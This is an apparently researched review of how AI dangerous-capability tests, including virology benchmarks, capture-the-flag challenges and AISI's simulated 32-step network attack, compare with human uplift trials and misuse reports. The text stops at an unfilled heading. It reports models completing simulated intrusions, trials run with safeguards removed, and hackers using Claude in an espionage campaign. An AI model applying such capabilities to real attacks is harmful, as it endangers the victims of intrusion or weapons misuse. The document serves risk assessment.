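# Checking AI capability tests in simulated environments against human trials and real-world misuse

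## The question and the three kinds of evidence

AI companies and government institutes test new models for skills that could help someone do serious harm. They worry that a model could help a person make a dangerous pathogen or break into computer systems, or that it could break into them itself. Nobody can test these skills on a real victim or with a real weapon, so testers use stand-ins such as written questions, hacking puzzles and mock company networks. When a model does well on these tests, someone at the company or in government has to decide whether real people could now do more harm than before. The score alone isn't enough to decide this, because a model might pass a virology exam and be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience, or fail to finish a mock attack and still save a criminal a week of work.

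The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a review of research on advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The reviewers found that evaluations before deployment do not always predict real-world behaviour, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. They also reported substantial uncertainty about how much the models' abilities raise the real-world risk from biological and chemical weapons, given the practical barriers to producing them, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

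Researchers can check the tests against two other kinds of evidence. In an *uplift trial*, they randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare how many succeed. In *threat-intelligence reports*, developers and security firms describe malicious activity they have detected, including some cases in which people used AI models already on the market.

### Basic terms

A *sandbox test* measures a model's dangerous skills in a simulated or closed environment, with no real victim or weapon. One example is a multiple-choice exam on why a virus culture has failed. Researchers call a fixed set of such questions a benchmark. A common format in cyber security is the *capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge*, in which the player hacks a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string, for instance by tricking a badly written login page into revealing the file that contains it. A *cyber range*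 is a larger, simulated computer network on which a player can attempt an attack of many steps, such as moving from one employee's laptop to the payroll server.

People can use a model as a chatbot or as an agent. In *chatbot use*, a person asks questions and acts on the answers, as when a student pastes in an error message and tries the suggested fix. An *agent* is a model that uses tools to carry out many steps itself. In 2025, one AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

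A *novice* is a trial participant with little or no training in the field tested, such as a history graduate asked to plan a cell culture. A trial's *endpoint* is the outcome that counts as success. For the history graduate, it might be a complete written plan or living cells in a dish, which are much harder to produce.

Comparisons of results also depend on elicitation and safeguards. *Elicitation* is the effort and skill used to get a model's best performance. A tester who gives the model a place to run code and ten attempts will usually record a higher score than one who asks once. *Safeguards* are the refusals, classifiers and account bans that limit harmful use. A classifier might scan a conversation and block a reply about making a pathogen more contagious. If testers examine a model with its safeguards off and criminals use it with them on, the two groups are in effect using different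 products.

### People alone, the model alone, people with the model

Suppose the task is to write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, within one day. Three success rates matter: those of people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. They are easy to confuse. The claim that the model can write exploits is about the model alone, while the claim that it makes attackers more capable compares people who have it with people who don't. A sandbox test of the model involves no people, so it doesn't measure that difference.

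Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that experiments on harmful uses should measure all three rates, each in its own condition. Participants in the human-alone condition keep their search engines and documentation, because a comparison with people who have nothing would exaggerate what the model adds. The AI-alone condition shows whether a good result from people with AI came from joint work or from passing on an answer the model had produced unaided. Vaccaro and colleagues also criticize red-teaming, in which testers try to coax harmful output from a model, because it ends once that output appears and rarely establishes what a motivated person could have done with a web search.

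The clearest example of how far the three rates can differ comes from a harmless field, medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Each person used either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People working with those models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better than the people using models, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

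In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of the conversations. Some of their knowledge was lost because people left symptoms out of their messages, and more was lost because people left the model's correct suggestions out of their answers. These are old models, and someone pursuing a weapon would presumably try harder than a volunteer given a made-up medical case, so the figures shouldn't be applied to biology or hacking. But they do show that a model can score about 95% alone and give its users no advantage.

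### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

*Uplift* is the change in what a person can achieve when AI is added to the resources they already had. The word suggests improvement, but the change can be zero or negative, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the neutral term "treatment effect". Organisations also use the word differently. The UK's AI Security Institute ties it to bad actors and real-world harm, researchers at the think tank RAND apply it to any gain in human performance from AI, and OpenAI has used it for one model version's improvement over another, a comparison that involves no people.

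In an invented trial with 200 novices in each group, 20 succeed without AI (10%) and 30 succeed with it (15%). The uplift is 15 − 10 = 5 percentage points as a difference, or 15 / 10 = 1.5 as a ratio, meaning that people with AI succeed one and a half times as often. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, which they write as U = HAI / H (people with AI over people alone), because it has no units and can be compared across tasks that are scored differently.

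The difference and the ratio each leave out information. A rise from 60% to 65% has the same 5-point difference as the invented trial, but its ratio is only 1.08. A rise from 0.1% to 0.15% has the same ratio as the trial, 1.5, but yields only one extra success for every 2,000 people who try. Estimating how many more attacks to expect requires the difference and an estimate of how many people would try.

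The ratio is undefined when nobody succeeds without AI, since H is then zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a sign of a new capability, meaning that the model has enabled people to do a task they could not do without it. In a small trial, however, the same result can occur by chance. If the true success rate without AI is 10%, a control group of 20 people will have no successes about one time in eight.

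The model's own success rate can again change how the result is interpreted. Suppose that in the invented trial the model, working alone as an agent, succeeds in 40% of attempts. The novices with AI succeed in 15%, which is a gain of 5 points but still far below the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues have a second ratio for this comparison, S = HAI / max(H, AI), which divides the combined rate by the rate of whichever does better alone. Here it is 15 / 40, or about 0.38. An institute worried about the worst case would look at the 40%, because an attacker who let the agent run by itself would do better than the novices did.

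All these figures also depend on what the control group could use, because a model may add a lot for people who otherwise have only a search engine but very little for people who already have a virologist's help. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials and found that control groups varied widely. Some studies limited them to basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others gave them human experts or alternative software.

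### Checking a test against something outside it

People who design school and university tests have long had to ask whether a score means anything beyond the test. One of their methods is to compare scores with an external criterion, a separate measure of what the test is meant to assess. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) repeats the usual example from the American testing standards, which is comparing test scores with grade point averages. The score is informative to an admissions office if high scorers go on to get good grades, but otherwise the test may mostly measure test-taking skill. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the AI version, in which the question is whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment.

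The further a claim goes beyond what a test measured, the more support it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that the model can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, a high score on written virology questions needs little further support to show that a model would answer other written virology questions well. It needs much more to show that a novice with the model could grow a virus, because that also depends on manual skill, equipment and patience.

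Bean and colleagues carried out a check of this kind with 236 questions from a standard medical benchmark, chosen to match their scenarios. They scored each model on the questions and compared the scores with how well people had done using that model. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark, but people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also tested whether a language model playing the patient could replace the human participants, and those results matched the human ones only weakly.

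The dangerous fields have much less data to compare. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using regression to estimate uplift from benchmark scores, so that developers could reserve human trials for spot checks. The regression would need trial results for many models. In mid-2025, Paskov and colleagues' interviewees discussed 16 distinct studies, only six of them mainly about biology. One interviewee pointed out that rerunning a trial on a newer model means recruiting new participants. For now, comparisons between sandbox scores and trials usually cover only a handful of models.

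The outside measure can be wrong too. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026) points out that when researchers use human judgements to check AI-generated data, the humans can also make mistakes, and a disagreement may mean that the thing being measured was badly defined. An uplift trial measures volunteers on a stand-in task. Researchers can't recruit terrorists or criminal hackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and incentives differ from an attacker's, and the task has to be safe and legal. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that if the lab environments in a cyber study weren't realistic, "then who cares about the uplift". Vaccaro and colleagues would like researchers to show that a stand-in task predicts performance on similar tasks before drawing conclusions about the dangerous one.

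Misuse reports describe real attackers and victims, but they cover only what somebody detected and chose to publish. A developer can watch the accounts on its own service, but it will tend to miss a careful user who splits a suspicious project into innocent-looking questions. It also can't see what someone does with a freely available model they have downloaded and run at home.

### Can it, does it help, has anyone done it

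A sandbox test gives evidence about whether the model can do a task, an uplift trial about whether access to the model helps people do it, and a misuse report about whether anyone has used the model to do it. A "no" to one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

A model that fails a cyber range has failed to complete the whole attack by itself, under that team's elicitation. A human attacker may need help with only one step and can do the others themselves.

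A finding of no uplift applies only to the people, task and model in the trial. Researchers have to narrow a misuse scenario to one or a few routes to study it, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on routes nobody studied. The same interviewee distinguished how well people use AI for the task now from how well they would use it after a few more years of practice, two questions that are often confused. A trial measures the first, but a developer about to release a model often wants to know the second. Trials can also be too small to detect an uplift. The median study in those interviews had 110 participants. With 55 people in each group, the invented uplift from 10% to 15% would mean five or six successes in one group and about eight in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues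 therefore ask researchers who find no significant difference to test whether the effect is demonstrably small before they call a model safe.

An absence of misuse reports is even harder to interpret. It could mean that the model is no use to attackers, that its safeguards stopped them, that few people wanted to try, or that those who tried went unnoticed. Even a confirmed case doesn't establish uplift. A report may show that an intruder used a model at every stage of a break-in, but there is no equally skilled intruder who attacked the same target with only a search engine to compare against.

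## What the simulated tests reported

In early 2025, AI models began to outscore professional virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Both results suggest that a model could do some of an expert attacker's work, but the organisations that published them mostly claimed less, and several explained why the scores might not carry over to real attacks.

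### Written tests of laboratory biology

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, has questions about laboratory methods and experiments that went wrong. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, most of which include an image. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model's results.

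Each question lists several statements, and the model has to pick out all the correct ones. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the model gets no credit for a question if it makes one wrong choice or misses one correct statement. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and safeguards.) Human experts average 22.1%, which is better than it sounds because each question requires several correct judgments. If a question had five statements, someone who judged each one correctly three times out of four would get full marks only 24% of the time, since 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24.

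OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered 42.0% of the questions correctly, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 41.4% correctly, according to SecureBio's results in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). o3 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post on the website of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Scores from different documents aren't always comparable. OpenAI's earlier system cards report scores on an easier version of the test, in which the model chose a single answer. The Beam results cover only the 107 questions without images.

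The METR post, whose author later helped run a laboratory trial, says it was still unclear how far the scores translated into help for novices. It doesn't make the obvious prediction from o3's result, that a novice could use the model in place of a virologist's advice and succeed at work that would otherwise be too hard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise treats the VCT as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

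LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a multiple-choice test of general biology research skills. Anthropic uses the four parts that cover interpreting figures, understanding laboratory protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning, which means assembling a piece of DNA and copying it inside cells. The score for each part is the share of questions answered correctly. Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline on protocols, sequences and cloning, but fell well short on figures. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that its successor, Opus 4.1, scored 69% on protocols, 71% on sequences, 56% on cloning and 46% on figures.

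Anthropic used these scores to track progress between models and did not forecast that a model could guide someone through routine bench work, although the scores seem to imply it. There is also some evidence that the multiple-choice format inflates the models' scores. OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 of the protocol questions. Each describes a published protocol with a serious error added, along with the failed result, and the model has to explain the fix in its own words. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience had a median score of 42%, and every model OpenAI tested scored lower. The models and experts differed from those in Anthropic's comparison, so the change of format may not fully explain the different result.

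*LABBench2* (2026), a harder successor to LAB-Bench, found a similar result. It asks for open answers and sets more realistic tasks, such as finding information or working from files. Accuracy fell by between 26% and 46%, depending on the model. But AISI has reported that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, on writing protocols and on laboratory troubleshooting.

### From biology scores to risk levels

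Anthropic assigns its models AI Safety Levels (ASL), and a higher level requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold for weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Most of Anthropic's tests are what it calls rule-out evaluations. If a model does badly enough on one, Anthropic concludes that the model isn't yet dangerous at that level. A good score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, but it means the test can no longer rule that out. This was true of the VCT by May 2025, when even Anthropic's older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was above the threshold, which Anthropic had set at the experts' average. According to the METR post, companies could once rely on models doing worse than experts on biology benchmarks, but models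 now do better on most of them, so benchmarks alone aren't enough to assess the risk.

Opus 4's other results were mixed. It gave better answers than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic would have been concerned at 27, though it considered the human grading unreliable. As an agent, Opus 4 attempted two long virology tasks that involved designing genetic sequences and writing laboratory protocols. Anthropic had decided in advance that scores below 50% would be reassuring and scores above 80% alarming. In the best of five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, and it scored 72% on the second. In another test, models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and also get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Every model met one requirement or the other, but none met both.

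Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that they were needed, but it did not predict that the model would enable an attack. It released the weaker Sonnet 4 under the ASL-2 standard. Its evidence included automated tests and a small trial in which people wrote weapons plans. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, who questioned both models at length, thought the models' critical errors would have prevented many actors from succeeding. Anthropic wrote that it wasn't sure how uplift in its tests translates into the real world, or how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge.

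OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2025, when it treated GPT-5 as High in biology, the level in its policy at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached this level. It described the model as on the cusp of the threshold and wanted its safeguards working before a more capable version arrived.

Both levels are therefore decisions about how much protection to apply under uncertainty. If a later trial found little uplift, it might show that the precaution was early, but not that either company had made a false forecast.

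OpenAI and Anthropic remained cautious in their 2026 system cards. In August, OpenAI treated its new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in biology and chemistry. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more capable overall than its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that the risk of catastrophe from releasing Opus 4.8 remained low "given our current mitigations". Because that risk conclusion assumes the safeguards are on, it doesn't show what someone could do with the model if they failed.

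### How a hacking score is produced

In a CTF test, the model runs commands on a virtual machine with standard hacking tools and sees the results. It solves a challenge if it retrieves the hidden string. Testers usually repeat each challenge, and how they count the repeats makes a large difference to the score. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. OpenAI counted success within 12 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* uses the average success rate across attempts.

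If a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its average success rate is 10%, but its chance of at least one success is 72% in 12 attempts (1 − 0.9¹²) and 96% in 30. An attacker trying to break a stolen program on their own computer can fail 29 times without alerting anyone, so the 96% is relevant to them. But on a company's live network, each failure might alert somebody.

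CTF challenges are also easy to reuse, and RAND has given them to human participants with and without AI. But some of the public sets have become too easy for the newest models. Cybench is a benchmark of 40 challenges from four hacking competitions, of which Anthropic runs 35. In August 2025, Opus 4.1 solved 18 of the 35 with 30 attempts at each. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had a 100% success rate on single attempts, according to *Section 3*, a set of notes on that model's system card.

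Tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, use one of two scoring methods. OpenAI gives the model a goal and records only whether the model reaches it. One of its scenarios requires breaking into an online shop through its database and then using stolen passwords to move to other machines. OpenAI ran each scenario 30 times and also tried a version that gave the model a rough plan. AISI counts how many steps of the attack the model completes, so a failed attempt still earns partial credit.

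### The models available in September 2025

The cyber findings on Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 matter because these models were on the market in September 2025, when hackers used Claude in an espionage campaign that Anthropic later disclosed.

Opus 4.1 was a small update to Opus 4, and Anthropic gave it only automated tests, so most of the detail comes from the May 2025 system card. Across the categories it lists, Opus 4 solved 23 of 29 easy challenges, 5 of 15 medium ones and 3 of 14 hard ones, with 30 attempts at each. An easy challenge would take one expert less than an hour and a half, and a hard one well over four hours. Opus 4 solved 31 in total and Sonnet 4 solved 25. *From Scripts to Strategy*, by Irregular, the security firm that tested the models with Anthropic, reports the same two totals but gives the number of challenges as 48, whereas Anthropic's categories add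 up to 58.

Anthropic regarded its network tests as the closest to real operations. Opus 4 solved two of four challenges that involved several machines, and Sonnet 4 solved one. Opus 4 also attempted attacks on three ranges of 25 to 50 machines, using attack software developed with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and didn't test Sonnet 4 on these ranges. In July, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) described clear progress on multi-step attacks, but also difficulty keeping to a long plan when something unexpected got in the way.

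Anthropic concluded from this that the models did not have "catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". It set no formal risk level for cyber. It applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4.1 because of concern about weapons, so they don't show how it judged the model's hacking skills.

The conclusion leaves open the possibility that someone could use these models in a serious intrusion. Anthropic was ruling out something bigger, such as unskilled groups scaling up attacks that cause economic catastrophe. In the same system card, Anthropic wrote that a model with moderate success at web hacking could still give meaningful uplift, and that one able to explore a network by itself could make experts more capable.

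OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5 was more explicit about realistic targets. The reasoning version solved none of the five range scenarios unaided, and with hints it occasionally solved two of the easier ones. A smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, did better, but it solved only one easy scenario unaided, in 2 of 30 attempts. Pattern Labs, as Irregular was then called, ran its own tests on the main reasoning model, which solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs predicted from these results that in real use the model would give limited assistance to a moderately skilled operator and would not automate complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI placed the GPT-5 series below High in cyber, but warned that its scores were probably lower bounds, because better tools or prompting could raise them.

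In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its first model with High cyber capability, again without definitive evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. A month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model with the same precautions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

| Model | System card | Level for biological weapons | Level for cyber |
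|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3, as a precaution | No formal level |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | ASL-2 | No formal level |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | ASL-3, as a precaution | No formal level |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | August 2025 | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | August 2026 | High | High |

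### "The Last Ones"

AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network spread over four subnets, or separate sections, according to Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*. The agent's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it has to map the network, exploit weak software, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar programs function. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the attack has 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

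Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to trusted cyber defenders, averaged 22 steps. It was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

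Ten attempts are too few to reliably separate models with similar completion rates. If two models each had a 45% chance of finishing, their totals would differ by three or more about one time in four, so the gap between 3 and 6 could be luck. The jump from no completions to several is harder to dismiss as luck, because the later Mythos checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That range is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

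The scores also depend on how much computing the testers allow. AISI let the agents use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per attempt. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that each tenfold increase in computing adds about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better if allowed more tokens.

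The range had no active defenders and lacked the defensive software a company would often have. The agent faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered security alerts. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. In July 2026, AISI again listed the missing defences as current limitations.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, once somebody had given it access and told it to attack. This claim has more conditions than the prediction a completed run seems to support, that the model could take over a real company's network. AISI made no prediction about well-defended systems, and in May it repeated, as quoted by Help Net Security, that its evidence does not show "how these capabilities will perform against defended enterprise systems".

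In its April post on Mythos Preview, AISI said it planned to test models on ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response. It has also tested several models on a staging copy of its own systems, with the same detection and defences as the live ones. AISI reported that every model found weaknesses worth fixing, though finding a weakness is much easier than taking over the network before anyone notices.

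## Trials of AI help with written biology and weapons-related tasks

In most published trials of AI help with biology and weapons-related work, participants answer questions, analyse data or write plans at a computer. They don't grow cells or handle hazardous materials, so these trials measure the quality of the answers or plans but not whether participants could do the physical work.

### The published trials

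*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift from 2023 to 2026, including its own. Two had no comparison group: one was a classroom exercise, and in the other, three experts scored a model's answers. Of the remaining nine, three took place in a laboratory, with 8, 10 and 153 participants, and six were written trials. The three written trials from 2024 found no significant uplift, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large one.

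| Written trial | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | No significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | At most mild uplift, not significant after correction |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 people per group | Uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Uplift ratio of 4.16 |
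| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 novices | "Below threshold overall" |

The RAND teams used models from the summer of 2023 and OpenAI's participants used GPT-4, so better models may explain some of the change. But the tasks, the participants and the scoring changed too, and six trials are too few to separate these causes.

Both trials from 2026 tested novices. Gupta and colleagues left out people with more training because they wanted to know whether a model enables people who couldn't otherwise pose a threat. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials that test only novices leave out people who would gain more from a model's help.

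The table omits some trials, such as a virology uplift trial in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5. But few developers had published such trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic. It leaves out OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, possibly because the institute counted only trials of newer models.

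### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at the AI data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, took their problems from eight existing sets of tasks. Participants with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They could also compare answers from different models. Participants without AI could use the internet but had to avoid search engines' AI summaries.

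Ten of the 57 novices had mostly studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. Over two months they worked through written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI, and most did a single long task.

Strictly speaking, only the programmers took part in a randomized trial. An advantage of alternating is that it compares each person with themselves. But the ten non-programmers produced all the answers on six of the eight task sets (nearly 400, based on the paper's counts of questions and participants), so the results for those sets depend heavily on how those ten people happened to use the models.

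The task sets included the VCT, LAB-Bench, and questions on molecular biology and on working safely with human pathogens. Participants had up to an hour and a half for a typical question and 13 hours for the longest task, Long-Form Virology. In that task, they spent the first two hours reading a scientific paper and then worked through a six-part written procedure.

People with AI did better than people without it on seven of the eight sets. They averaged 27.7% on the VCT, against 5.1% for people without AI, and 41.3% on the pathogen questions, against 10.4%. Participants submitted their best guess every 30 minutes, and on most sets the scores of people with AI rose as they worked. The scores of people without AI hardly changed with extra hours of searching.

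The exception was Long-Form Virology, where people without AI averaged 58.2% and people with it averaged 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because everyone had received the key paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. The explanation is plausible and suggests that much of the models' value elsewhere came from finding and sorting information. But the result is weak evidence either way, because only about 15 people attempted the task and the researchers had accidentally left a section out of the instructions.

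### What the figure of 4.16 means

Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They label the interval as one for an odds ratio, which isn't the same as a ratio of success rates. The odds of a correct answer are p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of being right.

Accuracy without AI was about 5%, so the odds were 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds gives a success rate of 0.219 / 1.219, or about 18%. This fits the paper's statement that AI raised accuracy from approximately 5% to over 17%. If 4.16 were a ratio of success rates, accuracy with AI would have been about 21%.

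The uplift is about 12 or 13 percentage points as a difference and about 3.5 as a ratio of success rates. With the same 5% baseline, the ends of the confidence interval correspond to success rates of about 12% and 27%. Even 12% would be a large improvement, but at 27% novices would still get nearly three-quarters of the problems wrong.

Logistic regressions produce odds ratios. Zhang and colleagues used them for other yes-or-no outcomes in the study, adjusting for differences in participants' ability and question difficulty. This adjustment matters because the same ten people answered so many of the questions. It also means that the odds ratio of 4.16 is an average over very different tasks and wouldn't necessarily apply to a new one.

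### Comparison with experts and with the models alone

Experts had answered four of the task sets without AI, and novices with AI outscored them on three. The novices scored 27.7% on the VCT, against 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on the pathogen questions, against 31.0%. Experts scored higher on molecular biology, with 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%.

This comparison doesn't establish that AI makes a novice as good as an expert, because the experts spent only 15 to 30 minutes on each question, while the novices could take up to 90. The experts might have done better with as much time. More time wasn't enough on its own, though, because novices without AI had just as long and scored about 5% on the VCT.

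The models usually did better alone than the novices did with them. On molecular biology, a model alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices using models. In their notes, about 83% of participants described checking a model's answer against something else, and about half were unsure which of several models to believe. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may throw away the good one when they check, which may partly explain the gap.

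People were overconfident with or without AI. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. In an exam, a confident mistake loses one mark, but someone following a long procedure might not discover it until much later.

Novices using AI most clearly outperformed the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. The novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. But they stopped collecting answers to the exam early because a few participants had found some of its questions online, so some of the advantage may have come from looking things up.

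### What role safeguards played

Participants used the models with their ordinary safeguards in place. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of those with AI had little difficulty obtaining information relevant to dual-use research, which can be used for both benefit and harm. Scale AI also describes this finding as self-reported by participants in its summary.

The 89.6% figure comes from notes that participants wrote after each task. The suggested questions for these notes covered what had been unhelpful or frustrating, but did not mention safeguards. A language model then searched the notes for complaints about refusals and safety filters, and found them from 10.4% of participants. The other 89.6% includes anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it. The labelling was also rough, because under a separate heading for refusals the model marked 22.1% of people in the condition without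 AI, who weren't using a model that could refuse.

Many of the questions also gave a model little reason to refuse. The VCT, for example, leaves out explicitly hazardous material. But when the researchers gave Long-Form Virology to four models directly, two refused most or all of it, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. The trial shows that safeguards rarely stopped novices from getting help with these particular tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about whether safeguards would stop somebody asking for help with a weapon.

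Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to try something else. Their trial did not test this.

### Anthropic's trial of weapons-acquisition planning

Anthropic's 2025 trial tested a task closer to the misuse that developers worry about. According to the Future of Life Institute, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, so the trial estimated what a person could do after getting past those safeguards. The outside firms SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

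The ratio was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. It compares the quality of plans, so it doesn't mean that two and a half times as many people could have obtained a weapon. It also doesn't show how good the control group's plans were. If that group had averaged 10 points out of 100, a ratio of 2.53 would mean about 25 points, which is still a poor plan, whereas an average of 35 would mean about 89. A plan can also earn most of the points and still fail because of one mistake.

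Each group had only 8 to 10 people, so one or two unusually good planners could change the averages considerably. Gupta and colleagues classify the trial's statistics as descriptive. The ratios therefore give only a rough idea of the uplift's size, and the gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 may be partly due to chance.

Anthropic considered the trial alongside other evidence when it chose ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 and ASL-2 for Sonnet 4. The specialists who found critical errors in both models' help also reported "substantially increased risk" from Opus 4 in certain parts of the acquisition pathway, according to The Stack. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic's description of the ASL-3 step as "precautionary and provisional". Sonnet 4 did not receive ASL-3 safeguards despite its ratio of 1.70, so Anthropic did not treat every ratio above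 one as a reason for stronger protection.

Epoch AI asks whether the company's evaluations supported the decision, and notes that models already had near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. The decision therefore depends more on human trials and expert judgment, and this trial was small. A company can't rule out a danger when a trial with so few people gives a ratio of 2.53, but that result is weak evidence that the danger exists.

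### The trial with 527 planners

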